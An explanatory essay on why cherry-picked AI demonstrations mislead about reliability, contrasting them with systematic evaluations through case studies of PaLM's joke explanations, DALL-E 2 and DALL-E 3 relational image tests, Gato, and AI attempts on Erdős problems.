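# Chosen Demonstrations and Systematic Evaluations as Evidence for AI Timelines

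## What is the difference between a chosen demonstration and a systematic evaluation?

Google announced the AI system PaLM on 4 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April, and DeepMind, a research company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced Gato on 12 May. Over the same period, many people shortened their "AI timelines", meaning their estimates of when AI will match humans at most intellectual work, and the dates forecast on the site Metaculus also moved earlier. All three announcements included test scores, but much of what impressed people was a handful of jokes, pictures and conversations that the developers had picked without reporting how many other attempts had failed.

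Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, introduced Google's language model PaLM with examples of its answers: an explanation of an original joke about a whale, films guessed from emoji, and a C program translated into Python. The language researcher Sebastian Ruder, in *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP*, was most impressed by the joke explanations, which Ruder had not expected from models at the time, but still called them anecdotal evidence.

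DALL-E 2 made pictures from written descriptions. On launch day, Fortune readers saw a photorealistic corgi on a beach, and Kahn's *Move over, Photoshop* (2022) told them that a user only had to type "a corgi on a beach". Few readers could check this, because the preview began with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). Everyone else saw what OpenAI and those users chose to post. Failures were occasionally published too. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Do Wall-E and Salvador Dali Have in Common* mentions a request to put the Eiffel Tower on the moon, which produced a moon in the sky above the tower.

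Gato was a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It had about 1.2 billion parameters, which was small for the time. Google DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) showed a chart of Gato's scores alongside ten captioned photographs, a dialogue and a series of frames of the arm at work.

### The terms

A chosen demonstration is a system output that someone selected to display, usually without stating how many attempts it took. A video of a teenager sinking a basketball from the halfway line is a chosen demonstration. In a systematic evaluation, the tester fixes the items and the scoring before seeing any outputs, and reports failures as well as successes. A coach who schedules a hundred free throws for Tuesday and records the result of each one is running a systematic evaluation.

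The denominator is the total number of attempts that produced the displayed successes. Making five halfway-line baskets in six attempts would be astonishing, but making five in 500 would mostly show that the player kept trying. The error rate is the share of attempts that fail, so a player who misses 30 of the coach's hundred free throws has an error rate of 30%. A timeline update is a change in someone's probabilities for the date at which advanced AI arrives. Similarly, a scout who watches the video might raise their estimate of the chance that the teenager turns professional by age 21 from 5% to 10%.

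Best of N means making N attempts and showing or scoring only the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A system that fails nine times in ten therefore has a 65% chance of producing at least one good example in ten attempts, and a chance of more than 99% in fifty.

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, an early independent test, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the system fourteen deliberately difficult prompts and looked at ten images for each. At least one image fully met the request on five of the prompts, but all ten images did so on none of them. DALL-E 2 therefore scores 36% if one success in ten is enough, and zero if all ten images must succeed. Marcus and colleagues hold that the proper measure depends on the use, since an illustrator can pick the best of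 ten or a hundred images, while safety-critical work calls for a much higher standard.

### What a demonstration can leave unstated

A viewer could turn a demonstration into a rough measurement if they knew how many items the developer tried, how many outputs the system produced for each, who wrote the items and when, and how success was judged, but any of these facts may be missing.

One difference is how many of the system's outputs a reader sees. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the DALL-E 2 paper, opens with nine striking pictures, including a portrait of Salvador Dalí with half a robot's face and a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. The caption calls them "selected" but doesn't give the number of prompts left out. The pictures that users posted came from a pool that Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research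 preview update*, put at over 3 million images by 18 May. A person who had seen a thousand of them had seen at most one in three thousand. Most of the others were not necessarily failures, but people outside OpenAI had no way to tell.

The number of outputs per item is a separate matter, and here Ramesh and colleagues did something useful. In an appendix they printed random samples for three of the nine opening prompts, the Dalí and the teddy bear included. That removes the selection among pictures and leaves the selection among prompts, so a reader can judge how dependable the system was on a teddy bear in Times Square and learns little about prompts that never made the front page. (The system also did some choosing of its own. In one version it drafted two internal representations of each image and kept the one that better matched the caption. Choosing of that sort is part of the product,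 and every user gets the benefit of it.)

It matters who wrote the items and when. A person can keep rewording a request until it works. Google's image system Imagen, which followed DALL-E 2 in May 2022, drew astronauts on horses when people asked for a horse riding an astronaut. Then a Google scientist, Behnam Neyshabur, found a wording that produced the right picture. In *Horse rides astronaut*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the episode as a reason to separate two questions: whether a skilled user can get the right image from the system, and whether the system understands the sentence. Neyshabur's picture shows that a skilled user can get the image, but without the wordings that failed, it would also seem to show that the system understands the sentence. The date of an item matters because a model may have memorised an old joke and its explanation from its training data. Narang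 and Chowdhery guarded against this by describing PaLM's jokes as novel and absent from the web.

Viewers usually judge a demonstration after they have seen the picture. Thousands of different images would pass as a vibrant portrait of Dalí with a robotic half face. Far fewer would pass as a red cube on top of a blue cube, and Ramesh and colleagues report that DALL-E 2 struggled more than GLIDE, OpenAI's previous image system, on that prompt.

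The same issue arises with AI's recent solutions to open problems in mathematics, some of them famous. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the remark and call the announced solutions a numerator without a denominator, because the number of attempts is unknown. They fixed 68 open conjectures in advance, nearly all from the problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and gave each of five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A proof-checking program judged the results. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 3% of the conjectures, and the other four resolved none. These figures probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because Bloom had picked the problems for difficulty and a model could find a correct argument but fail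 to write it in the form that the checker requires. The result doesn't diminish the proofs that AI has found, but it measures how often the models succeed, which a list of announced proofs can't show.

Earlier in the year, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported one celebrated solution alongside a new database in which 1 to 2% of AI attempts on Erdős problems succeeded. Even a published denominator needs careful interpretation, though. One team screened 700 Erdős conjectures that a database listed as open and counted 13 as addressed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 in 700 is not a success rate, because in eight of the 13 cases the AI had found an existing solution in the literature, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were really open.

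### Every launch carried both kinds of evidence

The three announcements of 2022 offered more than showmanship. The web page with the whale joke also reports that PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard language tasks and solved 58% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, up from a previous best of 55%. A reader could therefore learn from the page that PaLM got about four in ten of these problems wrong, but no such figure accompanies the joke.

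Ramesh and colleagues ran what they call systematic human evaluations, in which people compared images from DALL-E 2 with images from GLIDE. DALL-E 2 won 48.9% of the comparisons on photorealism and 45.3% on fidelity to the caption, and did clearly better only on diversity, with 70.5%. Someone who had seen only the gallery would hardly have guessed that GLIDE, the older system, was level or slightly ahead on photorealism and caption fidelity. However, the comparisons used the research version of DALL-E 2, while the gallery came from a production version that OpenAI had trained for longer and on more data, so the results cannot supply the error rate missing from the gallery.

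*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's paper on Gato, combines systematic evaluation with sample outputs and states how the samples were selected. The team ran Gato 50 times on each of 604 control tasks, such as games and simulated robots, for about 30,000 runs in all, and averaged the scores. To show how Gato captions photographs, they took the first several images from a held-out set and printed the first three captions for each, "without cherry-picking". They describe the sample dialogues as "hand-picked" and warn that Gato's replies were often superficial or factually wrong.

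So the selection was mostly disclosed. But even an honest demonstration gives almost no evidence of reliability. One good explanation of a whale joke could come from a model that succeeds nineteen times in twenty, or from one that succeeds once in twenty and was given a few dozen tries.

### Marcus and Alexander

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, published in Scientific American in June 2022, Marcus argued that the showcases hid old problems. He was partly answering a senior DeepMind figure who had declared "the game is over" in the search for human-level AI. Marcus wrote that systems still failed at unusual combinations of familiar things, and that these failures were usually "buried in the fine print". He said companies had started publishing by press release, which let them decide what outsiders knew. He called the result "demoware", a software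 industry term for a program built to look good in a demonstration but not necessarily good enough for the real world. He thought human-level AI was probably still decades away.

The fine print is a fair description, but the labs' own papers also contain the failures Marcus cites. OpenAI's researchers had published the example he used against DALL-E 2, the red and blue cubes. His example against Gato was a photograph of a pitcher for which two of three captions described players who were not there. Marcus called these the system's top three guesses, but they were the first three captions sampled, from a part of the paper where DeepMind had not selected the outputs. The pitcher was not an unusually bad case, since another photograph in the set got one caption about a man biting a kite and another about a parked truck. The complaint about access is stronger. Marcus reports in *What does it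 mean when an AI fails* that he asked OpenAI and Google for access to their image systems, got no reply, and relied on other people's accounts for every test.

Scott Alexander expected the same failures to go away. His Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a developer shows off a new system, a critic finds trivial tasks that it fails and concludes that it lacks real intelligence, a bigger model of the same type then does those tasks, and the critic moves on to slightly harder ones. As evidence, Alexander gave a recent version of GPT-3 nine prompts that Marcus had used to show failures in its predecessor, the language model GPT-2. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version scored four and a half.

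Marcus acknowledged the improvement but said the underlying weakness, the lack of any model of how the world works, remained. Ernest Davis, who had devised many of the prompts with Marcus, objected that Alexander had retested only past failures and so could not see whether other answers had got worse. The objection is strong because these systems answer partly at random. A model with a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly would "fix" about half of its old failures on a second run without having improved. When Davis reran the whole set, he found a much smaller gain, and some answers had got worse.

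Alexander then narrowed the claim, saying he expected particular minor flaws to mostly disappear with the next update, and agreed that Marcus would find plenty of new ones in GPT-4. He also gave a 66% chance, on Astral Codex Ten, that before 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. Lists of repaired examples cannot settle this forecast about an error rate, because new models could correctly answer every prompt on the critics' lists and still fail just as often on untried prompts. Measuring the error rate requires testing each new model on fresh prompts of equal difficulty and counting all the answers.

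## How reliably could PaLM explain jokes?

The jokes made the strongest impression of all the examples at PaLM's launch. Ruder called the model exceptionally good at explaining them, and The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it’s great at analyzing them* (2022) described the skill as another step toward human-level intelligence. The impression lasted into 2025, when Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, said on a podcast in June that a system which can say why a joke is funny really does understand. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of research on computer humour, quotes the remark and traces it to PaLM.

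"Exceptionally good" and "great" are claims about how often PaLM succeeded. The evidence for them was the whale joke on Google's launch page and six more jokes in the accompanying paper.

### How Google set up the examples

Each prompt began with a line introducing explanations of jokes, followed by two few-shot exemplars, which are worked examples that show a model the task. Each exemplar was a joke with a short explanation. One joke was that kleptomaniacs take things literally, and the other was that you should borrow money from pessimists because they never expect it back. The new joke followed, and PaLM had to continue the text.

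In one of the six jokes, the speaker plans to fly home on 6 April. The speaker's mother is delighted, because the stepfather is giving a poetry reading that night, and the speaker now arrives on 7 April. The joke never mentions a dislike of poetry, so a reader has to infer it. The new flight comes one day after the reading, and the mother's news is the only thing that could have prompted the change. PaLM correctly explained that the mother wanted the speaker to attend, but the speaker did not want to go and so moved the flight to the following day.

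PaLM explained another joke less completely. In the joke, a programmer tries 10,000 random restarts of a neural network, is accused of overfitting, and concludes that "no good seed goes unpunished." A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Trying 10,000 seeds and keeping the best, a form of best-of-N selection, makes a network look better than it is. PaLM recognized the pun on "no good deed goes unpunished" and defined a seed correctly, but it described a good seed as one that produces a good random number generator and didn't explain why anyone would object to 10,000 attempts. Whether this answer passes may depend on whether the grader requires an explanation of the whole joke or only the pun.

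Google's procedure was stricter than that of many demonstrations. The researchers wrote the jokes themselves to keep them new to PaLM, although The Next Web quotes them acknowledging that the jokes share abstract premises, such as wordplay, with existing ones. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *Are PaLM outputs cherry-picked?*, describes the other safeguards. The team wrote the worked examples for the prompt before running any tests and never changed them after seeing PaLM's answers, so they could not reword the examples until the model did well. They also used greedy decoding, in which the model always adds the word or piece of a word it rates most probable. The same prompt then gives the same output every time, so the team could not generate many explanations of one joke and publish the best.

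It is also unclear how the researchers chose the jokes. The paper's rule about writing prompts in advance refers to "full exemplar prompts", and the commenter could not tell whether this meant only the two worked examples or the test jokes as well. If it meant only the worked examples, the researchers could have selected the jokes heavily without reporting it. Even if it covered the test jokes, which the commenter thought would rule out selection, a team could write forty jokes in advance, edit none of them, and print only the six that went well, so the number of jokes PaLM was tested on is unknown.

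The prompt also identified each input as a joke, so the examples tested whether PaLM could explain jokes, not whether it could distinguish them from ordinary sentences.

### The same prompts on GPT-3

A LessWrong user then tried Google's prompts on GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), copying the exemplars, the six jokes, and five multi-step inference puzzles. Before starting, the user promised to publish the first result for each joke and puzzle, whatever its quality.

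| Joke | PaLM's explanation | GPT-3's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes with a new language model turn into a whole evening | Right: the speaker lost hours without noticing | Right: the speaker lost track of time |
| A couple get excited about food smells, doorbells and people they saw five hours ago | Right: they behave like dogs | Wrong: two separate jokes about personality types, one with a pessimist borrowed from the exemplar |
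| The flight that moves to the day after the poetry reading | Right | Mostly right: it included the wish to avoid the reading, amid generalities about mothers and daughters |
| No good seed goes unpunished | Partly right: the pun, but not the overfitting | Wrong: a lecture on how neural networks learn, with no pun |
| *War and Peace* holds no fear for someone who has reviewed an intern's entire "CL" | Right: the code review was even more daunting | Partly right: the comparison, but with "CL" as a cover letter and the project as a small one |
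| A zebra is a striped animal and an umbrella keeps off rain | Right: an anti-joke, with an obvious answer where the listener expects a funny one | Wrong: a play on words about two things that protect you |

A lenient grader would give GPT-3 credit for two of the six jokes and partial credit for a third. It did worse on the five puzzles, reaching what was evidently the intended answer on none of them, while PaLM did so on all five. In one puzzle, a man called Trevor drives out to see the mountain with all the heads on it, and the question asks for the capital of the state directly to the east. PaLM's answer identified Mount Rushmore, placed it in South Dakota, and gave Minnesota as the state to the east and St. Paul as its capital. GPT-3's answer put Trevor in Wyoming and never named a city.

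Some of those marks are debatable. One question was whether a programmer named Guido, who keeps having to look up a basic feature of Python, could be Guido van Rossum, who created the language. PaLM answered no. GPT-3 answered that it is possible but cannot be determined from the text, which is arguably the better reply to the question as worded. PaLM also reached a correct answer using a wrong fact, giving the speed of a commercial airliner as about 480 km/h when airliners cruise at nearly twice that.

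The comparison is uneven, mainly because the test jokes came from PaLM's showcase. If Google published only the jokes that PaLM explained well, any other model would tend to look worse on them, and PaLM itself would tend to look worse on a fresh set. Davis raised the opposite objection to Alexander's retest, which used only prompts that an earlier model had failed.

The settings differed too. PaLM's outputs involved no randomness, while GPT-3's did. The user had also set GPT-3 to write ten drafts each time and return the one with the highest probability under the model, so each answer was the best of ten by probability, not by anyone's judgment of quality. On the zebra joke, GPT-3 returned nothing until the user added the word "Explanation:".

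The jokes may have favoured PaLM. One uses "CL", short for "change list", Google's name for a set of code changes submitted for review. A LessWrong reader didn't know the term and, after looking it up, could still think of three possible interpretations of the joke. The exercise had eleven items and no independent marking. It is good evidence that PaLM was better than GPT-3 on the items Google chose, but it can't show how large the gap would have been on items chosen by others.

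### Tests that counted the failures

None of the later tests discussed here included PaLM, so they don't provide its missing error rate. They do show how other models from the same period and later performed when researchers chose the jokes in advance and counted every answer.

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) based its test on the New Yorker's weekly contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon. One of the researchers wrote explanations of 651 captioned cartoons, as if for a friend who had missed the joke. The models received five worked examples and written descriptions of the cartoons, so the test didn't depend on their ability to interpret images. Three crowdworkers then compared each human explanation with a model's, without knowing which was which, and a majority vote decided which was better.

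People's explanations beat those of a specially trained GPT-3 in 87.8% of pairs. GPT-4, which the team added in 2023, did far better, but the human explanation still won 88 of 130 pairs (67.7%). Equally good explanations would each have won about half. GPT-4 won 93% of its comparisons with text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that the LessWrong user had tried, so the explanations improved greatly in one generation.

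These preferences don't measure how often GPT-4 was wrong, because a judge may choose the better of two correct explanations. In 83 of the 130 comparisons between people and GPT-4, the three judges did not all agree. The 39 in which all three preferred the human explanation are more informative, because GPT-4 had usually misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cave dwellers in a hole look at a man in a cave, and in the caption one of them complains about modern architecture. GPT-4 took the hole to be the modern architecture, but the joke is about the cave. The design also favoured people somewhat, since the researcher who wrote the human explanations had first dropped any cartoon whose joke they did not understand.

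New Yorker captions are only one kind of humour, and a rather dry one. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, tested whether the kind of joke matters. They collected 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types:

- puns on one word with two meanings, such as "croaked" for speaking hoarsely and for dying
- puns on two words that sound alike, such as "dyed" and "died"
- popular jokes from the website Reddit that need only common sense
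- popular Reddit jokes about particular people or events in the news

Eight models each explained every joke in about 100 words, producing 4,800 explanations. One of the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy (no mistakes) and again for completeness (nothing important missing). An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Two outsiders rescored 320 of the explanations, and their judgments of whether an explanation was good matched the researcher's about 80% of the time.

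The models did best on puns that use one word with two meanings, then on sound-alike puns, then on common-sense Reddit jokes, and worst on topical jokes. GPT-4o, the strongest of the eight, kept a fairly high success rate on all four types, while the others' success rates dropped sharply on topical jokes. No model was reliable on every type. Completeness scores were generally lower than accuracy scores, so omissions were a bigger problem than fabrications.

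Loakman and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success. If sound-alike puns are the baseline, as the published coefficients imply, the odds of a good explanation were about 1.8 times as high for a pun on one word (e^0.583), 0.60 times as high for a common-sense Reddit joke (e^−0.511) and 0.56 times as high for a topical one (e^−0.574). At these ratios, a model that explained half of the sound-alike puns well would do the same for about 64% of the one-word puns, 38% of the common-sense jokes and 36% of the topical jokes.

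The models found the common-sense jokes almost as hard as the topical ones, so a lack of outside knowledge cannot be the whole reason they struggled with jokes other than puns. Knowledge did matter for some jokes, however. One suggested that the detergent brand Tide could afford an advertisement during the Super Bowl, an American football final with famously expensive airtime, because it had found a new market in teenage snacks. The joke refers to a craze in 2018 in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. The three large models whose answers Loakman and colleagues reprinted all mentioned the craze. Their smaller versions all missed it, including GPT-4o Mini, which explained the joke by saying that teenagers are messy eaters.

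This test was easier than Google's in one respect, because it used jokes from public collections, whereas Google's were new. The researchers think the models had probably seen most of the public jokes in training, though seldom with explanations.

Even success with puns can be shallow. *Pun Unintended* (2025) reports that language models averaged above 83% accuracy at telling puns from other sentences on existing test sets. When the researchers slightly altered some sentences so that they only resembled puns, accuracy on this set dropped by 50%. The models had been relying heavily on a sentence's similarity to familiar puns. When asked to explain the puns, only three models correctly identified the words that made the pun in more than 70% of cases. Google's prompts could not have exposed this weakness, because Google always told the model that a joke was coming. The nearest thing to a trap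 was the zebra and umbrella example, which contains no wordplay and fooled GPT-3 but not PaLM.

The 2022 impression held up best for simple wordplay. The whale joke depends on "pod", which can mean a group of whales or a cluster of Google's computers, and later models explained this type of joke best. PaLM also explained several jokes about everyday situations, a harder type, but its success rate is unknown because we don't know how many it attempted. The showcase included no jokes about public figures or events. Most of the models that Loakman and colleagues tested came out two years or more after PaLM and still explained such jokes badly, so PaLM was probably unreliable on them too. Concluding in April 2022 that a machine could explain jokes in general therefore went well beyond the sample.

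### Newer models

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for a recent model. For each of about 300 captioned cartoons, mostly of the New Yorker kind, it lists one to three facts that any correct explanation must include, 499 in total. In one cartoon, two sharks discuss carrying the groceries while a swimmer stands on one of them, and the required fact is that the swimmer is the groceries. Each model explained the joke from a written description, and GPT-4o checked whether the explanation covered each fact.

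OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of the facts, and the next-best models covered roughly 80%. The cartoons averaged 1.7 facts each, so o3 would have completely explained about four in five jokes if its misses were spread at random, and somewhat more if they clustered in the hardest cartoons.

The score for a model as strong as o3 is more likely to be slightly too low, although Narad and colleagues call these scores upper bounds. Their reason is that, in a check against human experts, GPT-4o wrongly passed 15% of the bad explanations and wrongly failed only 7% of the good ones. But most of the 300 explanations in that check were good, so those percentages amount to about 16 wrongful fails and 8 wrongful passes.

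On the hundred facts that models most often missed, o3 scored 60%. This score needs as much caution as a showcase does, because the researchers picked those facts after seeing which ones the models failed. The hard set is useful mainly for showing what sort of joke remains difficult. Wordplay made up 24% of the full set and 19% of the hard one, which fits the earlier finding that puns are easier. Cultural references made up 19% of the full set and 18% of the hard one, so they were no harder than average. They caused less difficulty here than in the topical Reddit jokes, perhaps because a caption that wins a magazine contest has to make sense to a wide readership, and perhaps because the models were newer.

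Two studies from 2026 found lower scores, but both used older or smaller models. In *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research*, Arnett, Nguyen and Jiang (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to explain why the audience laughed in transcripts of talks and sitcoms. They accepted 17 of 31 explanations. Many explanations failed because the transcript lacked something the audience had seen or heard, and the model invented a reason for the laughter. In one talk, the speaker asks the audience to call out answers quickly, starts them off with "black", and gets a laugh with "red". The joke probably depended on a slide.

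The researchers then rewrote the prompt so that the model first had to judge whether the text was sufficient, and the count rose to 27. This probably overstates the improvement, because they designed the new prompt around the errors on those 31 examples and then tested it on the same 31. Google's rule against changing the exemplars after seeing outputs prevents this problem.

*Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on several tests of humour in pictures. GPT-4o was the best model at matching captions to New Yorker cartoons, scoring 82% against 94% for people. On fill-in-the-blank questions about internet memes, the best model scored 60% and people scored 82%. These tests are multiple-choice, so they measure explanation only indirectly. Some of the scores also seem to result from faults in the set-up. For example, Gemma-4-31B, a recent model,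 scored 22% on the caption test, where random guessing among five options would give 20%.

Liang and colleagues tested only models with freely downloadable weights, apart from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The gaps they found between models and people therefore do not describe the leading systems of late 2026, and o3's 87.5% from the middle of 2025 is a better starting point. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best current ones probably explain an ordinary joke correctly most of the time, including many that depend on outside knowledge. It is less clear how often they still invent an explanation when part of the joke is missing, because the evidence comes from 31 transcripts and a small model.

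## How often did DALL-E 2 draw what it was asked to draw?

The galleries of DALL-E 2 pictures, first OpenAI's picks and then early users' favourites, didn't show how many pictures they were chosen from. Most of the nine prompts that open OpenAI's paper also describe a single subject with a costume, a style or a setting, such as a shiba inu in a beret, a dolphin in an astronaut suit on Saturn, or a cat dressed as Napoleon and holding some cheese. The things named in such prompts usually fit together in only one sensible way, as a teddy bear and a skateboard do when the bear is on the skateboard. The gallery therefore showed that DALL-E 2 could combine things that rarely appear together, but gave little evidence that it used the word "on" to decide which thing went where.

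Later in the paper, Ramesh and colleagues discussed a prompt whose wording does determine whether an image is correct, a red cube on top of a blue cube. DALL-E 2 often mixed up the cubes' colours. The researchers suspected that the problem lay in CLIP, the component that converts a caption or a picture into a list of numbers summarising its content. They thought the summary recorded the colours and the cubes without explicitly recording which colour belonged to which cube. When they encoded existing pictures with CLIP and had DALL-E 2 redraw them, the copies often swapped the colours of two objects. They also showed misspelled signs produced for a prompt that asked for the words "deep learning", and views of Times Square with little detail. These were also examples, and the researchers did not report an error rate with them.

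### Fourteen prompts from the critics

Marcus and colleagues did report how many prompts they tried. Of their fourteen difficult prompts, each used to generate ten images, five produced at least one correct image and none produced ten. They did not publish a total count of correct images, but they commented on the images individually, so a reader can make a rough count. Some verdicts are borderline. For example, one image shows seven pieces of pear in a ring, as the prompt asked, but the pieces could not all have come from one pear. Between 7 and 12 of the 140 images (5 to 9%) were right, depending on how one marks such cases.

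About half of the correct images came from one prompt, which asked for a couple in evening dress caught in a downpour with no umbrellas. The critics ran it three times with nearly the same wording and got six, five and two correct images out of ten. Chance alone could easily produce that much variation, so ten images give only a rough idea of how well a system handles a prompt.

The critics chose prompts that targeted DALL-E 2's suspected weaknesses, including relations between objects, numbers and negation, whereas OpenAI had chosen its gallery to show the model's strengths. The critics also ran three proposed captions through Google's image search to see how easily it found matching pictures, then dropped two and changed the third. So their results can't show how often DALL-E 2 satisfied an ordinary user.

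Still, the critics fixed the number of images and reported the prompts on which their suspicions were wrong. They had expected DALL-E 2 to struggle with a view from directly above, but it managed this consistently. It also drew a maple tree in January without leaves. They found that when a caption named only two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always included all of them. They also found that a requested feature usually appeared somewhere in the picture, though not necessarily on the right object. This last finding fits the explanation that OpenAI's researchers gave for the cubes.

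### Seventy-five prompts with random contents

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) left much of the choice of prompts to chance. They took 15 basic relations from research on how people perceive, learn and talk about the world. Eight were physical (in, on, under, covering, near, occluded by, hanging over, tied to) and seven involved an agent (pushing, pulling, touching, hitting, kicking, helping, hindering).

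They also listed six objects, such as a teacup and a knife, and six agents, such as a robot and an iguana. For each relation they randomly picked a pair five times, with a few restrictions, such as allowing only a blanket to cover something. This gave them 75 short prompts like "a box on a knife". When OpenAI's content filter refused a prompt, such as a man kicking a man, they randomly picked a new second item.

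The researchers kept the first 18 images DALL-E 2 produced for each prompt, 1,350 in all, and recruited people online to judge them. They excluded 11 people who failed attention checks, which left 169 raters. Each rater saw ten prompts with their images and selected every image that matched the prompt. The researchers reminded raters that all, some or none might match. An average of 23 people judged each image.

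On average, the raters accepted 22.2% of the images, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.3% to 26.6%. This is only roughly a success rate, because an image that half the raters accepted counts as half a success. Raters accepted more images for prompts with agents (28.4%) than for physical ones (16.9%). Conwell and Ullman suggest that raters may have been generous with vague relations, since a picture of one robot touching another could pass for one robot helping another. Touching scored highest of the 15 relations, at 42%.

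Results varied widely around that 42%. Raters accepted 87% of the images for "child touching a bowl" and only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman think the training pictures probably included many children touching bowls, so the words "child" and "bowl" were enough to produce the right scene. They also note that DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. They conclude that it had not learned the relations themselves, because someone who understands "touching" can apply it to any two things.

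The two prompts about touching aren't enough to establish this. They differ in both nouns, so DALL-E 2 may have been bad at iguanas, or at keeping two animals apart. A cleaner test would swap the two nouns and change nothing else.

DALL-E 2's error rate was about 78% for simple relations between randomly paired things. Ordinary users seldom ask for pairings as odd as a box on a knife, so it probably failed them less often. But the test prompts were only a few words long, whereas the critics' prompts often specified several relations at once.

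### What ten attempts would hide

DALL-E 2 returned ten images per request by default when Marcus and colleagues used it. If every image had an independent 22.2% chance of being right, the chance of at least one good image in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.222)^10 = 1 − 0.778^10 ≈ 0.92.

A user would then have a good picture to post for 92% of requests. Someone who saw only those posts could easily believe that the system almost always worked, even though more than three-quarters of its images were wrong.

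The true figure was lower, because the chance of success varied so much from prompt to prompt. The two touching prompts had an average success rate of 49% per image. If both had succeeded at exactly that rate, each would have had a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But the child and bowl prompt had a rate of 87%, which makes a success within ten attempts practically certain, while the monkey and iguana prompt had a rate of 11%, which gives it only a 69% chance. The average of those two chances is about 84%.

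The loss can be much larger. Suppose a system succeeds 70% of the time on a quarter of prompts and 6% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 22%, but only about 60% of prompts would produce a good image within ten attempts. In the extreme case, where 22% of prompts always work and the others never do, ten attempts are no better than one. An average of 22.2% is therefore compatible with anything from 22% to 92% of prompts producing a good image within ten attempts.

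### The same prompts on DALL-E 3

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Conwell and Ullman's prompts to DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2. They had to reword 25 of the 75, partly because OpenAI's filter rejected hitting and kicking, which they replaced with chasing and hugging. They generated ten images per prompt and again asked people to select every match. A language model may normally rewrite a user's request before DALL-E 3 draws it, but the researchers repeated each request until the wording came through unchanged. They therefore tested the image model without that help.

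DALL-E 3 did better on every relation. For "on", "in" and "near", average agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%.

Fu and colleagues then ran a cleaner test by swapping the nouns in 30 of the prompts, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. Agreement fell significantly overall, with large drops for "on", "in" and "chasing". It barely changed for "near" and "touching", which supports the method, because swapping the nouns doesn't change the meaning of those prompts. DALL-E 3 was therefore still relying partly on which arrangement was more common, as Conwell and Ullman had suspected of DALL-E 2.

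Rarity in the training data may not explain the whole drop. Fu and colleagues used a language model to estimate how probable each sentence was, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between that estimate and the raters' agreement.

Another 60 prompts each joined three things by two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder. A few combinations did well, but most got low agreement. One generation of progress had fixed many of the simplest failures, but slightly longer requests were still unreliable.

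### Alexander's bet with Vitor

Alexander had a bet about the same weakness. It began when Alexander asked DALL-E 2 for a stained-glass window showing a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, and DALL-E 2 kept mixing up the parts. Alexander expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research", and wrote on Astral Codex Ten that past experience suggested DALL-E 3 would solve them all in a year or two. A reader called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problems might be as hard as building human-level AI.

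In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Robots could replace people in the prompts, because some models refused to draw humans. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

A prompt counted as passed if at least one of its ten images was correct. A model could therefore win with three correct images out of 50 if each came from a different prompt, but lose with 20 if they all came from two prompts.

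| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, late 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth | No | No | 0 of 10 | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child in a desert riding a llama with a bell on its tail | No | Disputed | 0 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
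| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | 0 of 10 | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | No | Disputed | 2 of 10 | Yes | Yes |

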